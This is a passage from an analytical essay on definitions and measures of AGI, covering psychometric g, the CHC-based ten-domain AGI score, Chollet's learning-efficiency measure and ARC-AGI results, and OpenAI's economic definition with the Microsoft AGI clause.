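Ability tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve an equation. But Mitchell's point about the bar exam still applies, since a model may have memorized the answers. The planned four-ability analysis failed in the 591-model study, which hints that models' abilities may be organized differently from people's. But the study didn't test invariance, because nobody gave the same 12 tests to people. Ilić and Gignac also considered their measures of reasoning mediocre.

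Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average score a lot, but Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that the model's general intelligence had increased.

### Predicting new results

The argument that *g* is useful for prediction, whatever causes it, also applies to language models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to models' scores, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

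There is good evidence that factors in model scores can predict new results. Kearns describes a study in which Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Using only the weaker models, they predicted how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks, and their predictions were more accurate than ones based on model size or computing power. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. It uses these correlations to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the correlation comes from comparing models released years apart.

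The ADeLe Team considers a single number too crude for prediction. It rates each question by how much it demands of 18 abilities and compares those demands with a model's record. Given two questions from unfamiliar tasks, one that GPT-4o (a 2024 successor to GPT-4) got right and one that it got wrong, the team could use this method to tell which was which about 85 percent of the time. However, the two approaches partly serve different purposes, since a single score can be good at predicting which of two models will do better overall and still be poor at predicting which questions a particular model will get wrong.

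Most of these predictions use scores on one set of test questions to predict scores on another, whereas *g* also predicts results at school and work. Gignac and Szodorai want researchers to hold AI scores to a similar standard by checking whether the scores predict how much a system improves people's productivity or advances science.

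## AGI defined as the abilities of a well-educated adult

A general factor summarizes how a group of models differ, so it cannot be used to judge a single model. That requires a list of abilities and a standard for each, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 coauthors provide in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities, and they convert this definition into a score, with 100 percent meaning AGI.

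The coauthors include Marcus, who had called the GPT-4 paper a press release, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the score. The definition covers thinking and perceiving but not physical skill or the specialized know-how of particular jobs. The authors warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### Ten domains from CHC theory

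Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which Ilić and Gignac had tried to fit to language models, is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they build up through learning. Horn, his student, added more broad abilities, and Carroll reanalyzed old test data to produce a hierarchy with three levels. The top level is *g*, the second contains about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and the third contains the narrow abilities that make up each broad one, such as induction. Since about 2000, almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give one-to-one have followed this structure, explicitly or implicitly.

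Hendrycks and colleagues use the two lower levels and drop *g*. By the count in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they also leave out six physical or sensory domains. That leaves ten, each worth 10 percent of the total:

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
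| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
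| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from handling images and sound, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all. Better reasoning, mathematics and reading account for nearly all the rest. Neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. The pass mark is a hallucination rate below 5 percent on a set of very specific factual questions, and Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, put GPT-5's rate above 30 percent. (Adam Khoja is another of the 33 authors.)

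### Pass marks

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 zero for reasoning, although Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft thought it came close to human level. Most of the difference is in the scoring. The Microsoft team looked for things GPT-4 could do, while Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks and mostly give no points for falling just short. For instance, a model gets the single point for planning only if it scores at least 90 percent on each of two benchmarks.

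Some of these pass marks are also well above what a typical graduate would reach. Full marks for science require the top grade in two of three subjects on the AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Often only about the top fifth of test-takers get that grade. Full marks for calculus require working with functions of several variables. On Raven's matrices, a median score earns half the points, and full marks require a score at the 90th percentile.

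Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They report total scores for two models but not for any group of people, so it is hard to know how far below 100 percent an ordinary well-educated adult would score. The pass marks fit the well-educated adult only loosely, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming its comparison group precisely.

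The grading also allows for judgment. The definition specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Graders can use whatever tests are best at the time, so two graders could give the same model different totals.

### The zero for memory storage

In the tests of memory storage, a tester first gives the model something to remember, such as a short story, the hobbies of several invented people or a named cipher. The model then has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Finally, the tester opens a new session, with internet search and other outside tools switched off, and asks about the material. In one example, the user mentions a new body weight, and a week later the model has to use that figure, unprompted, to calculate the user's body mass index.

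GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because their weights stayed fixed after training. The 1994 definition did not specify what "learning from experience" means for such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues specify it for their own definition by requiring that what happens in one session still affects the model in a later one.

Khoja and Hiscott think this is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and they expect one about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024 to be enough. They think ordinary research and engineering can close the others, including those in vision. Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

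### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a full ten-domain score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, still relied on the 2025 scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd predicted that GPT-5.4 would beat 57 percent, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and notes that some of the proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation.

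Results on other tests suggest that GPT-5's score of 57 percent is well out of date as a guide to the best models. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this item to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

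Vision has probably improved too, though it remains a weak spot. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. These results don't show whether a 2026 model would pass the memory tests, which are worth 10 points.

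### What adding up the domains does

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90 percent, the same as a system with 90 percent in every domain. The second system might be a competent colleague, but the first would have to relearn the job every day, including who its clients are and what it had promised them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example and compare the condition to amnesia. They recommend publishing a model's whole profile alongside its total score.

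Adding up the domain scores makes no difference at 100 percent, which requires full marks in every domain, but it matters for claims about how close a model is to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott described GPT-5 as roughly halfway there, but earning half the points may not mean that half the work is done, particularly if one of the missing domains needs a breakthrough and others don't. Their 95 percent threshold is safer than it may look, because a model could reach it only by scoring at least half marks in memory storage.

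Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that punishes gaps:

**AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)**

Each s is a domain score, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings it down to zero. Fourati's final index averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this index GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent. (The plain average for GPT-5 is 58 percent in his figures, a point higher than in the table above.)

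The stricter index expresses a reasonable idea, but its results depend heavily on how it treats a score of zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would raise the mean to about 39 percent, and no memory test in the battery is fine enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1 percent.

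Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

### Whether the weights should be equal

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights are a strong claim, not a neutral default. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds suggests weighting each domain largely by how closely it relates to *g* in people, with sample weights that include 14 percent for reasoning, 7 percent for memory storage and 6 percent for speed.

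Applying those weights to the published scores gives GPT-5 about 64 percent. It also cuts the penalty for having no memory storage from 10 points to 7, although Reynolds's own example implies that the penalty should rise. The relation to *g* was measured in people who can all store new memories to some degree, so it shows how much it matters to be somewhat better or worse at this, but not what happens to a mind that can't store new memories at all.

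Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Reasoning tests predict how people do on other tests, but the same may not hold for AI, so the researchers gave every domain a weight of 10 percent to reflect "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. Equal weights seem more defensible than weights based on human results, although they are still a choice, as the researchers accept. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but keeps only five of its domains and scores sensory and motor ability separately.

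The weights within the domains get less attention but are just as debatable. Planning, which Bubeck and colleagues treated as GPT-4's main weakness, is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

### Using a theory of human differences

CHC theory describes how people differ, so, like the tests it is based on, it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has and a machine may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding tasks that are trivial for adults, such as judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on that task.

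Krakauer holds the AGI debate to the psychologists' meaning of "general intelligence", which concerns correlations. By that standard, the ten domains measure breadth, and calling their total "general intelligence" changes the term's meaning. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't need *g* for their purpose, because they want a broad checklist drawn up without AI in mind, so that critics can't accuse them of picking the tests that models fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts this but notes that they decided for themselves how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as passing.

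Models may also pass human tests by other means, mainly by training on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions, and they keep two sets of Raven's matrices private. Reynolds suggests repeating tests after a delay to expose answers based on matching patterns in the training data. A delay wouldn't help with a model whose weights are fixed, because it begins each new session in the same state however long the tester waits.

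A model can also fail a human test for a reason that would rarely apply to a person. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's-style test when the puzzles came as text than when they came as pictures. Nearly everyone who takes the test can see the shapes, so a person's low score reflects reasoning. Measurement invariance fails because a model's low score may reflect weak vision instead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore split the points for induction equally between text and pictures. But most of the ten domains, including memory and speed, involve pictures or video, so a model with weak vision can lose far more than the 10 points nominally assigned to vision.

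### Tools that stand in for an ability

Developers often work around abilities that a model lacks. To make up for weak long-term storage, they put weeks of notes into the text the model reads before each answer, which relies on its strong working memory instead. They also connect models to search engines, which reduces hallucinations without making the model's own recall more accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. In their view, long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

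People also keep notebooks and look things up, and an employer may not care where a system stores its memories. Someone deciding whether to give a model a job should test it with its tools on, but someone who wants to know which abilities the model has should switch them off. Hendrycks and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this, because they allow web search for questions about current affairs, such as who is president, which a model with fixed weights often couldn't answer otherwise.

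The software around a model can greatly change its score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses (the software that feeds a model its tasks and keeps its notes). The model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9 percent when the harness preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Any future memory score would need a similar description of the setup.

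### The ten domains and the seven abilities

Carroll and Cattell both signed the 1994 statement. (John Horn did not, although another psychologist, Joseph Horn, did.) Anyone who rejects the 1994 definition because of the people associated with it therefore has some reason to be uneasy about CHC theory too. However, the evidence for the theory comes from test data that other researchers can reanalyze, and doesn't depend on who signed the statement.

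The two lists overlap less than their shared history might suggest. A rough match looks like this:

| Ability in the 1994 definition | Closest part of the ten domains | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Think abstractly | Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan | Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solve problems | On-the-spot reasoning as a whole | 10 | 0 | 7 |
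| Comprehend complex ideas | Reading comprehension | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Learn quickly | Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn from experience | Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Some rows overlap, because deduction, induction, planning and adaptation all belong to on-the-spot reasoning. If each point is counted once, the seven abilities in the 1994 definition correspond to about 23 of the 100 points. The rest are for things the definition doesn't name, such as factual knowledge, spelling, hearing and speed. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in the domains closest to schooling (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), although Gottfredson had insisted that intelligence was more than book learning.

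GPT-5 scored 10 of those 23 points and GPT-4 scored 2. Bubeck and colleagues had used the same seven abilities to argue that GPT-4 was an early AGI.

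## Intelligence defined as efficiency in learning new skills

Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring system gives 1 point out of 100 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. François Chollet, then at Google, had already based a whole definition of intelligence on that kind of learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought AI researchers mostly measured what a system could already do, when they should have measured how efficiently it learned to do something new.

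### Buying skill

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using shortcuts that were useful only for chess and similar board games. Many researchers in the 1970s had expected a champion chess program to need planning, memory and several kinds of learning, because human players do. As in Mitchell's bar exam example, the same result is stronger evidence of intelligence when a person achieves it, because the person had to use general abilities to learn the game.

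Developers can give a program the same skill without those abilities, either by writing the knowledge in by hand or by supplying enough training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program will pass, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet's extreme example of gaining skill through data is a program that stores game situations with a good move for each and, in any new situation, copies the move from the closest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game. Legg and Hutter were willing to call a lookup table intelligent if it succeeded at a wide enough range of tasks, but Chollet would first ask how much data had gone into it.

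Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. In simplified form:

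**Intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)**

- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- Prior knowledge is the part of a good solution that the system already contains before it starts learning. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task barely counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system as it learns. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten steps, the next ninety don't count against it.
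- Generalization difficulty is how much of a good solution is still missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. It is zero if that program also passes the test.

Suppose a program is given two labeled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1 and the right label is true, this rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. A system that prepares only for what it has already seen will do badly on tasks like this, so solving them counts for more in the formula.

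To see the effect of experience, suppose two learners both reach 90 percent on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Suppose also that each example counts as one unit of experience and that both learners start with prior knowledge worth 10 examples. The fast learner gets 0.9 × 0.5 / (10 + 10), or 0.0225. The slow one gets 0.9 × 0.5 / (10 + 10,000), or about 0.000045. A test of skill would rank them equal, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is about 500 times as intelligent at this task.

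Now suppose that the fast learner's developers had built in knowledge worth 10,000 examples. Its denominator becomes 10,000 + 10, the same as the slow learner's, and the two tie. (In the full formula, built-in knowledge also lowers the generalization difficulty, so the fast learner could even come out behind.)

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a real system. Chollet measures knowledge and experience with Kolmogorov complexity, so, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, no program can compute the result in general, and it depends on the choice of programming language. The full version also weights each task by its value, which Chollet says is subjective. He offered the formula as a useful guide for building better tests, not as the one true definition.

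### Learning quickly and the other six abilities

Of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition, "learn quickly" is the closest to Chollet's idea. For Chollet, the other abilities matter because they help a system pick up new skills. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that schools similarly tend to call children gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing many facts.

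Efficiency in learning new skills seems too narrow as a complete account of intelligence. An elderly judge may be slow to learn a new phone and still reason very well about the law, and most people would call the judge intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a mostly friendly reply to Chollet, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

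Chollet's measure also largely leaves out long-term learning from experience. To keep the formula simple, he assumed that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, although he thought the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. A model that forgets everything between sessions loses 10 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' system, but it would not necessarily score lower on Chollet's measure.

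### The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted the tasks to require only what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. He excluded words and even arrows because people have to learn what they mean.

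Progress was slow at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winning entry in a 2020 competition scored 20 percent, and the best score by early 2024 was still about 34 percent, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. This supported Chollet's view that more data and computing power would not automatically produce this ability. The best entry in the 2024 competition then reached 55.5 percent.

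A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that at least two people had solved each task. The best competition score in 2025 was 24 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Large commercial models had also caught up by then. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the original set and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

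### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a set of possible actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine a game's rules in harder ways.

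The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with a human baseline, and only completed levels count. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that exploring and carrying out a plan both use up actions, so the total reflects how much an agent had to interact with the game to learn it. For each level, the baseline is divided by the agent's number of actions, and the result is squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent.

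Published descriptions of the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 differ. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among players who completed each level, based on tests of about 500 members of the public. This median excludes players who got stuck, so it is still a higher standard than a typical person would meet.

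OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games. This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games, because that statement means only that some people solved each one. A player who takes one and a half times the baseline number of actions to complete a level scores 44 percent for it, and a player who gives up on a level scores zero.

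AI scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within eight months:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
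| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but the other top scores on the page match the scores with retained reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. That comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of games.

### Where the system begins and ends

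A harness determines which parts of its own history a model can see, which tools it has and how often it can reason. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't specify these choices, and they mattered a great deal.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a problem with the official harness that came to light in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

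ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one carries over only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and also compresses long conversations. The adapter seems to do more than save long chains of thought, because it raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent even with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none".

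The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in treating the 62.7 percent from the standard harness as Astra's real score. The adapter contains no information about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3 percent on the public set with similar settings, so most of Astra's improvement over Sol must have come from the model itself. People also remember why they made their last move, so the score with the adapter is the more natural one to compare with human players' scores. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

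Some harnesses do supply the intelligence themselves, as in the example of the engineer's IQ program. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accordingly ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

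That rule can be hard to apply when a model makes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and for the maze game Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Astra invented these tools itself, which is a good reason to give it the credit. But the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad, and ARC Prize counts the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. As with the tools in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, where to draw the line between model and tool depends on what the tester wants to find out.

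### Training, vision and human priors

The most serious objection is that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what Chollet put in the denominator. It counts actions inside the game and ignores everything the model learned beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with should not take a test of this kind. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, which includes a great deal about games. Adult players have learned about games too, but from far less material. So Astra's result is good evidence that it learns a new game in fewer actions than most people, but it doesn't show that Astra is as efficient as they are when its training is counted.

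Developers may also have trained for this type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern would fit skill gained through practice on similar games, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

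Computing costs don't count toward the score either. Astra's 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, or around $340 for each of the 55 games that *Schema* (2026) counts in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it.

Some of the difficulty behind the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of early 2026 probably came from vision and spatial reasoning rather than from learning rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. A preview version of the model had scored 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is imperfect because the text games weren't exact copies and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently.

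Human priors are part of ARC-AGI's design. A machine that learned four-dimensional puzzles easily would get no credit for it on ARC-AGI-3, since people can barely do them. Chollet accepts this because he thinks every intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialized for some range of tasks, and the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can sensibly test for now. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes ARC-AGI a test of human-like learning, and psychologists haven't settled exactly which knowledge is innate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

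### What a perfect score proves

Models have now beaten all three versions, and each time ARC Prize has moved on to a harder one. This can look like changing the standard after models meet it. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet thought rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI. The gains came within months, but ARC Prize did not declare that AGI had arrived.

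ARC Prize said at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI, and its definitions support that position. In 2025 it described AGI as the point where no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. It now defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, with the same efficiency. Failure on one well-chosen task can show that a system falls short of either standard, provided the harness or format didn't cause the failure, but success on a finite set of games can't show that a system meets either one. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

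It got one prediction wrong, which was that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Once the best models understand the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas. That would be a bigger change than the earlier ones, because most people rarely have such ideas, so failing the test would be weaker evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary person.

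## OpenAI's and DeepMind's definitions of AGI by performance

Chollet's measure gives a system less credit for skill it gained from huge amounts of data, but definitions based only on performance give it full credit. OpenAI has used a performance definition based on economic value since 2018. In 2023, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed one based on how a system ranks against people.

### Most economically valuable work

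OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found no change in the charter since at least March 2019.

The definition has advantages. It needs no theory of how minds work, governments already collect figures on jobs and wages, and more people care whether software can replace workers than whether it can solve grid puzzles. But anyone applying it has to decide what "most" means.

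Suppose the work people do at computers accounts for half of all wages, and a system outperforms people on 80 percent of that work and on no physical work. The system then outperforms people on 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, of all paid work, so it is not AGI. If only computer work counts, the figure is 80 percent and the system is AGI.

Counting hours or tasks instead of wages gives other answers. Say that computer work pays twice as much per hour as physical work. The two earn the same in total, so computer work takes up only a third of the hours. Say also that someone draws up a list of 1,000 tasks, 700 of them computer tasks. If the system beats people on 80 percent of computer work however it is counted, the results are:

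| What counts | Computer work's share | Share on which the system wins | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all work | 50% | 40% | No |
| Hours, all work | 33% | 27% | No |
| Tasks, all work | 70% | 56% | Yes |
| Wages, computer work only | 100% | 80% | Yes |

The count of tasks is the easiest of these to manipulate, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) mention one database with 232 work activities and another with about 14,000 skills in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Splitting "write a report" into ten entries would increase the share of tasks that are computer work without changing anyone's job. Wages are probably the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but they also have a problem.

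Wages change when the technology arrives. A system might outperform people at work earning 60 percent of all wages, which is enough to pass. Employers then start using it, and pay for that work falls from 60 to 15 percent of the original total, while pay for everything else stays at 40. The system now outperforms people at work earning 15 out of 55, or 27 percent of wages, so it fails even though it hasn't changed. Using wages from 2018 would avoid this, but it would leave out every kind of job that has appeared since. Morris, Altman and colleagues at DeepMind argue more generally that a task's economic value varies with time and place and that advanced AI will probably change it a lot.

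The charter also leaves open which humans a system must outperform. A system could translate legal contracts better than the average adult, who can't do it at all, and still be worse than every professional translator. Employers would compare it with the professionals. It is also unclear whether "outperform" includes cost and speed. "Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a system that does excellent work only when a person checks every step, but the limit on checking is unspecified.

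OpenAI's wording has varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or autonomy. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the company's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. The word "cognitive" excludes physical labor, so the system in the example would pass. This definition is also easier to meet because a system only has to match humans.

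### Work without a price

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, before proposing their own. They liked that OpenAI's definition offers a yardstick and ignores how a system works inside. They mainly objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They granted that the market captures some of these abilities indirectly, since creative people write books that others buy.

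The objection is stronger for unpaid work. The charter's definition counts a nursery worker's care of a child but not a father's care of the same child, because only the nursery worker earns wages for it. This makes the definition a bad measure of intelligence. The omission matters less if the purpose is to predict what will happen to paid jobs, which may be closer to what OpenAI had in mind.

Morris and colleagues also thought that a definition based on economic value might require people to deploy a system before it could count as AGI. Laws or public opposition could keep a capable system out of hospitals, for example. They preferred to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone deployed it.

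### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. According to Willison, under the resulting clause Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

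According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The worry was reasonable because, if the contract had relied on the charter's wording, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights to the system in the table above by counting tasks instead of wages.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete threshold, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and the total came to about $100 billion.

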